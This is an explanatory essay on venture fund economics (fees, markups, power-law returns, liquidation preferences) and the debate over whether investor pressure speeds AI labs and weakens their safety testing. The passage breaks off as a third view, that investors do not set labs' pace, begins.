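# Venture fund economics, power-law returns and risk appetite in AI investing

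## How a venture fund works and how much of its money goes to AI

Venture capital is money that investors put into young, privately held companies in exchange for part of the ownership. These companies are usually too new and make too little profit to borrow from a bank, and the investors hope to sell their shares years later for much more than they paid. The modern form dates from 1946, when Georges Doriot, a Harvard Business School professor, founded the American Research and Development Corporation. Its $70,000 investment in the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation returned about $355 million over fourteen years, according to the National Venture Capital Association, which represents US venture investors (NVCA, 2026). The industry stayed small until 1979, when the US Department of Labor clarified a rule that had kept pension funds out.

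AI companies accounted for 82.7% of the value of US venture deals in the first nine months of 2026, according to the latest quarterly count from NVCA (2026) and the data firm PitchBook. They include OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models. People disagree about whether the way venture funds earn their profits affects how fast these labs release models and how much care they take. Their arguments depend on a few contract terms and accounting measures, which can be explained using a single fund as an example.

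### One fund of $100 million

A $100 million fund serves as an example here. Its size falls between the median ($10.8 million) and the average ($188.1 million) for US venture funds that closed in the first half of 2026 (PitchBook, 2026). A few enormous funds pull the average up. The fund is legally a partnership with a fixed life, typically ten years with an option to extend by one or two, though NVCA notes that extensions have become routine. The venture firm is the general partner and chooses the investments. The limited partners supply almost all of the money and have no role in day-to-day decisions. They are mostly institutions: pension funds, university endowments, sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) and the offices that manage wealthy families' money. The general partner commonly contributes about 1% of the fund's money.

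A commitment is a promise to pay later. A pension fund that commits $10 million keeps the money until the general partner calls for it in instalments, usually over the first three to five years. The general partner might call $500,000 in one quarter to buy into a company, then $1.2 million two quarters later. A limited partner that misses a call can forfeit its existing stake in the fund.

Some of the money called pays the management fee. The usual rate is 2% a year of the money committed, so this fund pays its manager 0.02 × $100 million = $2 million a year whatever the results, and $20 million over ten years if the rate never drops. That leaves $80 million for buying shares. (The same rate on a $1 billion fund comes to $20 million every year.)

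The manager in this example first invests $1.6 million in each of 25 companies, for a total of $40 million. Funds commonly invest in 20 to 30 companies. The manager reserves the other $40 million for later rounds in the companies that do well. Several investors usually join a round together, and one of them, the lead investor, negotiates the price. Suppose a company has 8 million shares and sells 2 million new ones at $2 each. The existing shares are then worth $16 million, which was the median in 2025 for a seed round, the earliest common stage. The post-money valuation is the price of a new share times the total number of shares, old and new, or $2 × 10 million = $20 million. The fund's $1.6 million buys 800,000 shares, or 8% of the company.

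The fund buys preferred shares, which carry rights that the founders' and employees' common shares lack. These often include a board seat, a veto over major decisions such as a sale of the company, and some protection if a later round sets a lower price. A liquidation preference also entitles the holders to be paid before common shareholders. If the company above is sold for $5 million, the investors who paid $4 million for a fifth of it receive $4 million, rather than the $1 million they would get from a split by ownership, and everyone else shares the remaining $1 million. When the sale price is high enough, preferred shareholders generally do better by converting to common shares and taking their percentage.

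Eighteen months later the company issues 2.5 million new shares at $6 each and brings in a new investor. The fund has sold nothing, but its accounts now value its 800,000 shares at $4.8 million, three times their cost. Investors call such a rise a markup. The new shares bring the total to 12.5 million, which would shrink the fund's stake from 8% to 6.4%. The fund keeps a reserve to prevent this, and it stays at 8% by spending $1.2 million on 200,000 of the new shares.

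Limited partners follow a fund's progress with two ratios. The paper multiple, or TVPI (total value to paid-in), is the cash returned plus the reported value of unsold holdings, divided by the money paid in. The cash multiple, or DPI (distributions to paid-in), counts only the cash and shares that limited partners have received. After two years the fund might have called $24 million and spent $4 million on fees and $20 million on shares that it still values at cost. Its paper multiple is 20 / 24 = 0.83 and its cash multiple is zero. Early losses like this are normal because the fund pays fees before its companies have had time to grow. Investors call the graph of returns, which dips and then climbs, the J-curve.

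By the end of year five, the same fund might have called $70 million, returned $7 million and hold shares it values at $98 million. Its paper multiple is (7 + 98) / 70 = 1.5, while its cash multiple is 7 / 70 = 0.1. Real accounts would first deduct the manager's expected share of the profit. NVCA reports an average paper multiple of about 2.0 by the sixth year for funds that began investing between 2010 and 2016, and roughly 1.3 for funds from 2019.

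A venture fund gets cash from exits, usually when a company is sold to another company or lists its shares on a stock exchange. US venture-backed companies had 1,463 exits in 2025, and only 49 were initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company lists by selling shares to the public. The median company that went public did so 7.85 years after its first venture round. Suppose the company in the example lists in year eight at $100 a share. The fund's million shares, which cost $2.8 million, bring in $100 million if the price holds until the end of the lock-up, the period after a listing when existing holders may not sell.

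Say the other 24 companies bring in $200 million. The fund has then collected $300 million against the $100 million that its partners paid in, a profit of $200 million. Carried interest, the manager's share of that profit, is commonly 20%, or $40 million in this case. The investors receive the other $260 million, and because the fund has nothing left to sell, both multiples finish at 2.6. Many funds pay carried interest only once the limited partners have earned an agreed minimum return, and the best-performing managers increasingly negotiate 25% to 30%.

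Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much harm the company causes. If a company in which the fund has invested $2.8 million causes $500 million of harm, and has $60 million in assets and no insurance, the victims can recover at most $60 million. The fund loses its $2.8 million, and the victims bear at least the remaining $440 million. The fund's limited partners have similar protection and can ordinarily lose no more than the money they committed.

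### Who pays for AI companies

Market statistics on "venture deals" cover more than investments by venture funds. PitchBook counts equity investments in startups from almost any outside source, including corporations, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds. This broader definition makes a large difference for the frontier labs. By the middle of 2026, OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion and Anthropic $124.3 billion, together slightly more than the $299.3 billion that US venture funds held uninvested according to NVCA's yearbook for 2025.

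Nobody publishes a full breakdown of how much each type of investor contributed. NVCA estimates that between a quarter and a third of the money invested in US venture-backed companies in 2025 came from investors other than venture capital funds. These outside investors concentrate in the biggest rounds. They took part in about 30% of deals, which accounted for 83% of all the money invested. In the first half of 2026, the rounds they joined totaled $379.4 billion out of $412.7 billion, or 92%. They contributed at most that share, since the total includes whatever venture funds put into the same rounds.

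Venture funds invest in the labs' rounds alongside other kinds of investors. Sequoia Capital, one of the oldest Silicon Valley venture firms, invested in Anthropic's $65 billion round of May 2026. *Anthropic S-1 Cap Table*, a guide from Allocations, which sells services to private investors, lists the venture firm Lightspeed and the mutual fund manager Fidelity in one earlier round, and Singapore's sovereign fund GIC and the hedge fund D.E. Shaw in another.

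Strategic investors are companies that invest partly to gain a customer, a supplier or a technology. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports from the two companies' filings that Amazon had put $18 billion into Anthropic by October 2026, and that Anthropic had committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud service by April 2036. Cloud marketplaces also supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) describes Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest commercial counterparties. NVCA cites industry estimates that up to 30% of AI deal value in 2025 involved such arrangements, in which a cloud company invested in a lab that then paid much of the money back for computing.

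Ownership of this kind may not carry votes. Amazon was due to hold 14.7% of Anthropic after its listing and Google 13.7%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it lists, describes a class of shares held mainly by strategic partners. These shares have the same economic rights as ordinary stock but generally no vote.

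Sovereign wealth funds took part in seven of the ten largest US venture deals of 2025 and put in roughly $25 billion, by NVCA's estimate. The main ones are from the Gulf states and Singapore. They also invest in venture funds as limited partners, so some of their money reaches AI companies through those funds and appears in the statistics as ordinary venture capital.

Public shareholders are the newest group. They have long funded Google DeepMind indirectly, through its listed parent Alphabet, but the privately funded labs had no public stock until 2026. That year the rocket company SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's lab xAI for $250 billion a few months earlier, listed and raised $75 billion. Anthropic followed in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Buyers in its public offering paid $93.5 billion, nearly all of it to the company, and seven chip and cloud companies, including Google,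 Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately (Anthropic, 2026). The two sales brought Anthropic about $117.6 billion, more than the $108.5 billion that all US venture funds together raised from limited partners between January and September.

### How much money, and how few companies

AI's share of US venture investment has risen almost every year for a decade. The table gives PitchBook's totals in billions of dollars, with NVCA's later figures for the first nine months of 2026. The shares and the last AI total are calculated from the published numbers.

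| Year | All US venture deals | AI deals | AI share | Raised by US venture funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 83.7 | 12.3 | 15% | 51.0 |
| 2021 | 358.6 | 121.2 | 34% | 166.7 |
| 2022 | 236.6 | 84.1 | 36% | 222.4 |
| 2023 | 166.2 | 70.6 | 42% | 111.1 |
| 2024 | 215.2 | 115.8 | 54% | 115.6 |
| 2025 | 319.2 | 209.0 | 65% | 74.9 |
| 2026, January to September | 515.8 | about 427 | 83% | 108.5 |

The last column is only a rough guide to what venture funds contributed in a given year, because a fund spends its commitments over several years and PitchBook leaves out funds that call themselves growth-stage. Even so, the gap between the money funds raise and the money invested in companies has become very wide since 2024.

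The tilt towards AI is weaker outside the United States. *PitchBook: AI dominates global venture capital* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that worldwide venture investment was $512 billion in 2025, with more than half going to AI. In the first three quarters of 2026 it was $698.3 billion, twice as much as in the same period a year earlier, according to *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (Kommersant, 2026). AI received almost two thirds of global venture funding in the third quarter, according to *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026).

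A few companies raised most of the US venture money in the first half of 2026. In the first quarter, five companies raised $195.6 billion (PitchBook, 2026), or 73% of the US total of $267.2 billion (GamesBeat, *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1*, 2026). In the second quarter, seven rounds of $1 billion or more raised $87.2 billion, including $65 billion for Anthropic. These twelve rounds, out of about 9,600 deals, made up more than two thirds of the money raised in the half-year. AI's share of the number of deals was 43%, half its share by value.

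Headline sums of this size also overstate the new cash. Investors had committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion before the round, and PitchBook notes that companies receive the money from many of the largest rounds in stages. The post-money valuation can also be too high, because it usually reflects the highest price in a round and some investors pay less.

The market outside the giant rounds has hardly grown. Deals under $100 million totaled roughly $105 billion in 2025 and $51.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about the same pace. Fundraising has also become concentrated, with Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Thrive Capital raising 48.1% of all the money that went into US venture funds in that half-year.

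Investors have not yet turned most of the value they have built up into cash. At the end of September 2026, NVCA counted 992 unicorns, which are private companies valued at $1 billion or more. Together they were worth $5.7 trillion at their reported prices. Eighteen venture-backed companies had gone public in the previous three months.

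## The view that venture capital's appetite for risk is worth its costs

Venture investors back companies knowing that most will disappoint, because gains from the few that succeed can cover the losses on the rest. These returns follow what investors call a power law, in which a few very large outcomes make up most of the total. Many investors, and some of the economists and journalists who study them, hold that this kind of investing benefits society enough to justify the waste and occasional manias.

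### Limited losses and unlimited gains

An investor who buys shares for $1.6 million can lose at most $1.6 million, but the possible gain has no such limit. Suppose the $100 million fund described earlier lost everything on 24 of its first 25 investments and made a hundred times its money on the last. It would have turned $40 million into $160 million. Turning down the last company would have cost the fund about a hundred times as much as any of the 24 failed investments.

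*The Power Law* (Mallaby, 2023), a history of venture capital, illustrates this with Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who became one of Silicon Valley's most successful investors. Khosla learned not to worry about investments that went to zero, since he could lose only the money he had put in. In the late 1990s he invited the network equipment maker Cisco to invest with him in the startup Cerent. Cisco thought it was too much of a long shot, and Khosla put in $8 million without it. Cisco offered $300 million for Cerent in December 1998 and agreed to pay $7 billion the following August.

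Khosla routinely accepted a nine-in-ten chance of failure if success would return more than ten times his investment. At exactly ten times, he would break even on average. Mallaby thinks the more common mistake is to invest too timidly, in obvious ideas that competitors can copy.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, made the same arithmetic a rule in *Zero to One* (2014). He and his co-author, Blake Masters, advise venture investors to back a company only if it could return the value of the entire fund, advice quoted in Athenarium's *Vertical progress, contrarian questions and start-up notes*. A $100 million fund taking an 8% stake would need a company that could plausibly be worth $1.25 billion, which rules out a sound business that will probably reach $200 million.

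Investors who follow this rule must accept frequent losses. In *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital*, Dixon (2015), of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, so a strategy can feel wrong even while it succeeds overall. Dixon found that the best funds lost money on investments more often than merely good ones did.

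All this explains why a fund would want risk, but the public's interest is different. A fund that turns down a future giant misses a fortune, but the public loses nothing if another fund invests. Google found two other firms to invest even though one venture capitalist is said to have asked a friend in 1999 how he could leave her house without going near the garage where Google's founders were working.

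### Paying for experiments

The economists Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) make a broader argument in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*. They point out that a few financiers decide which ideas get far enough to compete for customers. Only 462 venture firms were active in the United States in 2010, and a company like Google might have found no backer. Even at one successful venture firm, the scores that partners gave companies when they first invested barely predicted the results. If investors can't identify the winners in advance, someone has to fund companies to find out which ones will succeed.

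The economists show the value of testing a project before funding it with an example that costs $110 to bring to market. The project has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000 and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value is 0.01 × $10,000 − $110 = −$10, so a sensible investor turns it down. Now suppose the investor can test the project first. It has a one-in-ten chance of passing and, if it passes, a 10% chance of success, so the overall chance is still 1%. The investor spends the $110 only if the project passes, when its expected value is 0.1 × $10,000 − $110 = $890. A one-in-ten chance of $890 is worth $89, so the project is worth pursuing if the test costs less than that.

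The whole gain comes from stopping after a bad result. Venture investors make this easier by funding companies in rounds, each tied to a milestone such as proof that the technology works, and by bringing in outsiders to make a fresh assessment. Large corporations find stopping harder, partly because the managers in charge have careers at stake. Kerr and colleagues cite research showing that organisations that cannot end projects choose less experimental ones to begin with.

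Mallaby argues more generally that forecasts based on past data work when the future resembles the present but fail for the large disruptions that matter most. He says people discover that kind of future by experimenting. He also warns that venture capitalists often fail to live up to their own claims.

Some evidence suggests that society benefits from venture capital's appetite for risk. Kerr and colleagues traced companies that received venture investment between 1986 and 1997. By 2007, three quarters had shut down, but the survivors employed 3.6 times as many people as the whole group had at the start. In a matched group without venture money, two thirds had closed, and the survivors employed a third fewer people than the whole group had at the start. The comparison cannot separate what the investors contributed from their skill in choosing companies.

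The economists are more guarded about this view than the investors are. Venture funds prefer fields such as software, where tests are cheap and quick, and they largely abandoned solar power and biofuels after expensive failures. To build a reputation before raising their next fund, some funds have taken companies public too early.

Frontier AI labs also fit the venture capital model less well as they grow. In *Sebastian Mallaby on Venture Capital (Ep. 143)*, a 2022 Conversations with Tyler interview, Mallaby said that investing in stages limits the money lost when a company fails early. He thought venture capital poorly suited to projects that need billions from the outset, such as a chip factory, and would not use the term for investments in companies worth more than about $500 million. The case for funding cheap experiments is much stronger for a lab's first rounds than for a $65 billion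 round.

### What booms leave behind

Defenders also argue that periods when investors as a group pay too much are good for innovation. *Top AI investors say maybe it's a bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that AI investors made this argument at a Fortune conference in December 2025, while acknowledging that they might be in a bubble. Rob Biederman of Asymmetric Capital Partners told Fortune (2025) that in every boom at least 99% of companies fail and one or two become giants.

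The fullest version of this argument is in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* (2025), by the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Half of the argument comes from the economist Carlota Perez, who studied the manias around railways, electricity and cars. In her account, speculators pay for equipment that makes no financial sense at the time, the crash ruins them, and then everyone else uses the equipment. Telecom companies went bankrupt after laying far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s, and that fibre became the backbone of today's internet.

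The other half comes from the book *Boom*, in which Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber argue that a bubble coordinates people who have never met. Online shops made more sense once investors had funded internet providers and search engines, and the shops gave people a reason to go online. Thompson adds an example from Microsoft's contest with the browser company Netscape. In 1999 Microsoft introduced a way for a web page to update without reloading, which later made it possible to run working software in a browser.

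Thompson expects the AI boom to end in a crash. He says much of the money goes on chips, which companies write off over about five years, whereas the fibre laid in the 1990s lasts for decades. He puts more hope in chip factories and in power supply, where assets can last 15 to 20 years.

His examples only partly support the case for venture capital. By his own account, Silicon Valley's startups left behind ideas and trained people, while the lasting physical network came from telecom companies that had borrowed heavily. The historical cases also cannot show how much of the same technology would have arrived a few years later with fewer bankruptcies. And the argument rests on the assumption that what remains after the crash is useful or at worst harmless, which people who worry about advanced AI dispute.

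### The answer on safety

The risk these investors seek is financial. Khosla put $3 million into Impossible Foods, a startup that hoped to replace the meat industry with plant burgers. If it had failed, he would have lost that money and its founder would have faced some mockery. Defenders see no reason why an appetite for financial risk should make anyone careless about other people's safety.

They also expect investors to dislike harmful products for selfish reasons. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen (2023), a co-founder of Dixon's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, relies on what he calls market discipline, which forces sellers to learn and change or leave the market when buyers stay away. A venture fund has particular reason to fear a scandal because it typically holds its shares for years and cannot sell them quickly.

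Andreessen mainly argues that caution also harms people. He lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could reduce, and concludes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. He calls deaths that a blocked AI system would have prevented "a form of murder". As a historical example, he cites nuclear power, which he believes the world gave up because of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they have good reason to think it safe. The manifesto lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. His firm still promotes the manifesto, and on January 1, 2026 it reposted a conversation in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss it.

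Delay does cause harm, and a regulator who ignores that harm will make bad decisions. But regulators also have to count the lives that AI could end. Andreessen dismissed that worry in June 2023, four months before the manifesto, in an essay quoted by Fortune (2023). He wrote that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals" and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. His argument addresses the fear of a machine with desires of its own, but a system without desires could still do damage while carrying out the task someone gave it.

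Some investors distrust the people who ask for safety rules. Kyle Harrison, a partner at the venture firm Contrary, argues in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?* (2025) that large AI companies want regulation because it keeps smaller competitors out. He attributes each company's position to its finances, writing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft favour closed models that help them sell cloud computing, while Meta favoured open ones because it makes its money elsewhere. The same reasoning applies equally to venture investors, who profit when new companies can enter a market cheaply. A rule that helps an incumbent may still protect the public.

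Defenders of venture capital can also give it some credit for the AI labs that talk most about safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with researchers who wanted to develop AI carefully, had nothing to sell and needed a great deal of computing power. No bank would have lent to them. Defenders argue that without investors willing to take big risks, Google would still have built powerful AI, but with fewer safety-minded rivals. The argument has some merit, though venture funds were not the only possible source of money. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit supported by donations. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on AI risk, led Anthropic's first large round in 2021. Tallinn's fortune came from a venture-backed startup, however, so venture capital still contributed indirectly.

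### Whether financial risk stays financial

The weakest premise in the case is that investors can seek financial risk without adding to the risks that other people bear. Suppose the test in the $110 project costs $50, which leaves the investors with an expected profit of $39, and has a 1% chance of doing $10,000 of damage to outsiders, an expected harm of $100. Society is then $61 worse off on average, if nobody else benefits. With limited liability, the investors can lose only their stake, which was worth $89 before the test, so a 1% chance of losing it costs them less than $1. Harmful products do reduce the value of a holding, as the defenders maintain, but here that deterrent is about a hundredth of the expected harm.

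The defenders have a serious reply, because outsiders usually benefit. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its value and everyone else gets the rest. If the $100 that the project brings in on average is 2% of the total, other people gain $4,900. The possible damage would then have to be almost $500,000, about fifty times the investors' largest possible payoff, before the project did more harm than good.

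Damage on that scale is hard to imagine from a plant burger or an online shop, but whether the most capable AI systems could cause it is the main point in dispute, and an average drawn from past technologies cannot settle it. Investors who believe in the power law are also poorly placed to dismiss rare disasters, since their business relies on the idea that a few extreme outcomes matter more than all the ordinary ones.

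The way investors choose founders is also a problem. Mallaby explained in the interview that Thiel looks for outliers and boasts that most of his PayPal co-founders had made bombs in high school. Elon Musk once wrecked an expensive sports car while driving Thiel to a meeting at Sequoia, and laughed because he had no insurance. These stories prove little about how anyone runs a company, but they suggest that an investor who selects for boldness may get founders who also take risks with things other than money.

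Evidence would refute the defenders' view if it showed that companies under strong pressure from venture investors do more harm to outsiders than similar companies with other owners, that the extra harm outweighs what the public gains from the successes, and that the investors still come out ahead. A single scandal would not refute it, since the defenders expect many individual failures. If investors usually lost most of their money when their companies did serious harm, the defenders' answer on safety would look much stronger.

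## The view that fund economics reward speed and size, and that AI labs feel it

Critics of venture capital think that investors' appetite for financial risk adds to the risks other people bear. In their account, a few huge successes pay for all of a fund's failures, so investors push every company to aim for huge success. Fees grow with the size of the fund, so managers want large rounds. Markups help a manager raise the next fund, so managers prize companies whose price rises quickly. A fund must eventually return cash, so its managers hurry the companies it owns. The critics conclude that an AI lab that depends on its next funding round cuts back on work that does not show up as growth, including safety testing.

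Critics of finance developed the four claims about funds, based largely on older funds and companies such as Uber. The claim about labs comes from writers on AI governance. Each claim about funds gives a separate reason for haste, so one could be wrong without defeating the argument. But if the claim about labs is wrong, fund economics may have very little effect on AI safety, even if they matter a great deal to investors.

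### Pushing every company to be the exception

In *Venture Predation* (2023), the law professors Wansley and Weinstein argue that the power law makes venture investors focus on possible gains and care relatively little about losses. They say the most successful investors also "try to build" huge winners, using their board seats to encourage founders to take extreme risks.

Founders often have good reason to refuse risky expansion. Suppose each of a fund's 25 companies could sell today for $40 million, or keep expanding with a 10% chance of being worth $1 billion and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. A founder who owns 40% can have $16 million for certain or a 10% chance of $400 million, and many people would take the $16 million.

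The fund owns 8% of each company and would collect 25 × $3.2 million = $80 million if they all sold. One $1 billion company would bring in the same amount. If the companies' fortunes are independent, the chance that all 25 fail is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. The chance that at least two succeed, which would earn the fund more than selling all 25, is 73%. Founders can't spread their risk this way because each has only one company.

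Broughman and Wansley (2023) propose in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that investors win founders over through an unspoken bargain. The founder pursues the risky plan, and in return the investors let the founder sell some shares early, keep the job if the company struggles and have a soft landing if it fails.

The liquidation preference pushes founders the same way by making a modest sale less attractive. In the earlier example of a $5 million sale, it cut what founders and employees received from $4 million to $1 million. Broughman and Wansley conclude that people outside the bargain, including the public, bear risks without compensation.

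Tim O'Reilly, who founded a technology publishing company without venture money, makes a similar complaint in O'Reilly Media's *The fundamental problem with Silicon Valley's favorite growth strategy*. He criticizes *Blitzscaling*, a book by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and entrepreneur Chris Yeh about putting speed ahead of efficiency to capture a market. O'Reilly quotes their statement that Silicon Valley investors want exponential growth even if it costs more and makes failure more likely. He adds that investors leave steadier companies short of money. Hoffman replied in *Rocket launch explosion* (2019) that the aim was to grow quickly, not recklessly.

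If the critics are right, we should see companies adopt riskier plans after venture investors join their boards, and see investors oppose safe acquisition offers that founders would accept.

### Fees, markups and deadlines

In *We Have Met the Enemy… and He Is Us*, Mulcahy, Weeks and Bradley (2012) reviewed twenty years of investments by their employer, the Kauffman Foundation, in nearly 100 venture funds. They point out that a 2% fee on committed money pays managers more for raising bigger funds, and can give them a high income even when they don't return the money investors put in. They mostly blame limited partners like Kauffman for agreeing to these terms.

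Bill Gurley, a longtime partner at the venture firm Benchmark, told Fortune (2023) that a billion-dollar fund would have made the firm's management fees "five times as big". Benchmark resisted that temptation and raised $420 million for its next fund.

A bigger fund also changes which companies a manager can consider. A $5 billion fund that spread its money like the $100 million fund described earlier would have to start with $80 million in each company, and few young companies can use that much. *Crazy, and Rational*, a Venture Unlocked newsletter article on AI deals, says that only companies that already have large markups can take cheques that large, so the big funds all buy into the same ones. Funds of $1 billion or more took 68.3% of the money that US venture funds raised in the first half of 2026, up from 36.1% in 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *What the Q2 2026 PitchBook data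 means for founders* (2026). If the fee argument is right, a firm will write larger cheques as its funds grow, even when smaller investments would earn more per dollar.

Managers care about markups because they ask for new money long before they have sold many of their investments. In the Kauffman Foundation's holdings, the typical manager was raising another fund by the 27th month. Limited partners then had to judge the manager on reported values, often through the internal rate of return, the yearly growth rate that the reported gain implies. An investment that doubles in three years returns 26% a year, while one that takes ten years to double returns only 7.2%. A manager about to raise money therefore gains much more from a fast markup than from a slow one of the same size.

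In *On the Road to Recap* (2016), a post on his blog Above the Crowd, Gurley warned that write-downs could make it harder for an investor to raise the next fund. He thought anxious investors would go to great lengths to avoid a round at a lower price. They might even accept a new investor's harsh terms, which keep the headline valuation high but can later wipe out the other shareholders. In *The Gift and The Curse of Staying Private*, an interview on the podcast Invest Like the Best, he argued that fund managers, limited partners and founders lack proper incentives to value companies accurately.

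If this claim is right, reported returns will peak around the time a manager raises money, as Mulcahy and colleagues found in many of the funds they studied. Managers will also prefer a company that can soon raise again at a higher price over an equally good one that needs several years before it can.

Venture funds must return cash to their investors by a deadline, which limits how long a company has to grow. Wansley and Weinstein estimate that a company in a ten-year fund has about five or six years, after allowing time for the manager to choose it and sell it. The company need not be profitable by then, as long as a buyer expects profits later. If the deadline matters, a company whose investors are near the end of their fund should sell or list sooner than a similar company whose investors have just started one. Wansley and Weinstein acknowledge that managers increasingly extend their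 funds, which weakens the effect.

These critics agree that fund economics reward speed but disagree about how this affects companies. Mulcahy and colleagues complain that managers "flip" companies, selling them early to report a high yearly return instead of building them up over time. O'Reilly and Wansley worry about investors who insist on enormous scale. The fee argument is also in tension with the power law, because a manager with a comfortable income from fees has less need to gamble for a share of the profit and may care more about looking respectable to the next fund's investors.

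### From the fund to the lab

Gurley said he had "high anxiety" when he was involved with Uber and it was spending $2 billion a year more than it earned. Rogelberg (2026), in *Benchmark’s Bill Gurley*, reports that Gurley called the much larger sums at OpenAI and Anthropic "a scary way to run a company". The article also cites a February 2026 HSBC estimate that OpenAI would need another $207 billion by 2030 to pay for its cloud computing. A company that needs this much must keep its funders and computing suppliers willing to continue.

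Some writers on AI governance conclude that even a lab whose founders care about safety has to behave like any other profit-maximising company. An investor who pays billions for computing power expects the lab to sell the resulting model. If the lab seemed likely to withhold a model to protect the public when the law didn't require it, the investor could support a less cautious rival. The careful lab would then fall behind and lose its influence over how the technology develops.

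OpenAI and Anthropic both gave formal powers to bodies that are supposed to put the public first. The legal scholar Gad Weiss doubts that such structures can protect labs from investor pressure. His *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* argues that outsiders given these powers often lack the means to restrain insiders who seek profit. In a summary for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, he explains that investors and large technology companies keep informal influence because a lab needs their money, computing power and data.

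Testing is an obvious place to save time. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a month and has $9 billion left, so it needs new money within nine months. A model released today can earn revenue for up to nine months before then, but two extra months of testing would cut that to seven. Investors can see the lost revenue more easily than the benefit of testing, because an accident that was prevented leaves nothing to observe.

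The critics rarely consider that the investors with the most power over a lab may be strategic ones such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply computing as well as money. These companies don't depend on management fees, raise a new fund every few years or have to return cash after ten years. They may well push a lab to release models quickly, but that would not be evidence about venture funds.

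Caution can also be profitable. The same governance writers accept that a safe and reliable model is often the better product, and they expect the conflict to become serious mainly when being first is very valuable. Weiss notes that owners have a financial reason to support safety work that prevents lawsuits, reputational damage or unfavourable regulation. He also points out that unsafe conduct can come from failing to notice a problem, so a bad release does not prove that anyone put profit first.

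O'Reilly (2024) extends his argument to AI in *AI Has an Uber Problem*. He writes that people who put billions into AI expect to get their money back a hundredfold, and that the race to build the largest models has "already led to bad behavior". As an example, he cites reports that OpenAI trained its models on copyrighted works from pirate sites. If true, these reports show a company taking a legal shortcut, but they are not evidence of how thoroughly it tests for danger.

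The claim about labs would be stronger if a lab tested its models for less time when it was short of cash than when it had plenty, after allowing for differences in the models' capabilities. Anthropic's share sales of November 2026 offer one way to check this, because the money should have eased any pressure to raise another private round. But public shareholders may apply their own pressure, so unchanged testing times would be hard to interpret.

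### Choosing fast companies or making companies faster

In the weak form of the critics' view, investors select companies that are already in a hurry. In the strong form, they pressure careful companies into being less careful. Critics often move between the two without saying so, partly because the results can look identical.

Suppose 100 startups want money, half of them careful and half hasty, and investors fund 50. If the investors choose 40 hasty companies and 10 careful ones, 80% of the funded companies are hasty, although no company has changed. If they instead choose 25 of each and then persuade 15 of the careful ones to hurry, the share is again 80%. Anyone who studied only the funded companies at the end couldn't tell which had happened.

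The weak form is not harmless, because the public faces the same hasty companies in both cases. But the remedies differ. A rule limiting investors' power on boards could reduce pressure but would do nothing about selection. A careful founder facing only selection could stay careful but would run a smaller company. Under pressure, that founder might become less careful within the first few funding rounds.

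O'Reilly's account of ride-hailing is mainly about selection. He credits Sunil Paul, the founder of Sidecar, with the idea of a taxi service using ordinary drivers' own cars, and says Paul sought regulators' permission for it. Uber ignored the regulators. By 2015 it had raised $7.3 billion, against Sidecar's $35.5 million, and Sidecar closed. Uber's co-founder, Travis Kalanick, had earlier said that such a service would be illegal. He announced one after hearing that Lyft, another rival, had similar plans, so in O'Reilly's telling a competitor rather than an investor prompted him to change course.

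Founders can also change their plans before they meet any investor, because they know what investors like to fund. This would make companies less careful without leaving any record of an investor asking for it.

Critics have the most trouble showing that investors make careful companies less careful. Broughman and Wansley, who make the fullest case for investor pressure, acknowledge in a footnote that selection makes it hard to measure how much value investors add by taking part in a company's governance. Any harm is hard to measure for the same reason. Broughman and Wansley also cite a study that found investors improved companies' performance by replacing founders, which is evidence that investors can change a company but not that they make it reckless.

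Broughman and Wansley's theory also has to explain why investors now give founders more control and promise not to remove them. In their account, this leniency is the investors' side of the bargain, but it could equally mean that investors have lost influence. Comparing founders who sold some shares early with similar founders who did not would help decide between these explanations. If the bargain is real, the founders who sold should take bigger risks afterwards.

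The evidence for AI labs is even thinner. Weiss declines to generalise from OpenAI and Anthropic because two companies are too small a sample and much of the relevant information is private. With so few labs, statistics are unlikely to settle the question. An internal record of managers shortening a safety test that staff had planned, and giving the next funding round as the reason, would be more persuasive.

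## The view that venture investors do not set the pace of AI labs

On a third view, the critics are right that fund managers want growth and speed, but AI labs would move about as fast without these investors. Few people argue for this view in full. Lab leaders and scholars who study AI races mostly attribute the labs' haste to competition and don't mention venture funds.

### Founders who can turn investors away

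An investor has little hold over a company that can easily get the same money elsewhere. Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), a law firm's guide to financing terms, describes funds competing for stakes in a few AI companies while under pressure to invest money they have already raised. Founders use this competition to keep control of the board. Some also gain vetoes over later funding rounds and executive hiring. Investors may lose their usual veto over a sale of the company, except when the price would return less than an agreed multiple of what they paid.

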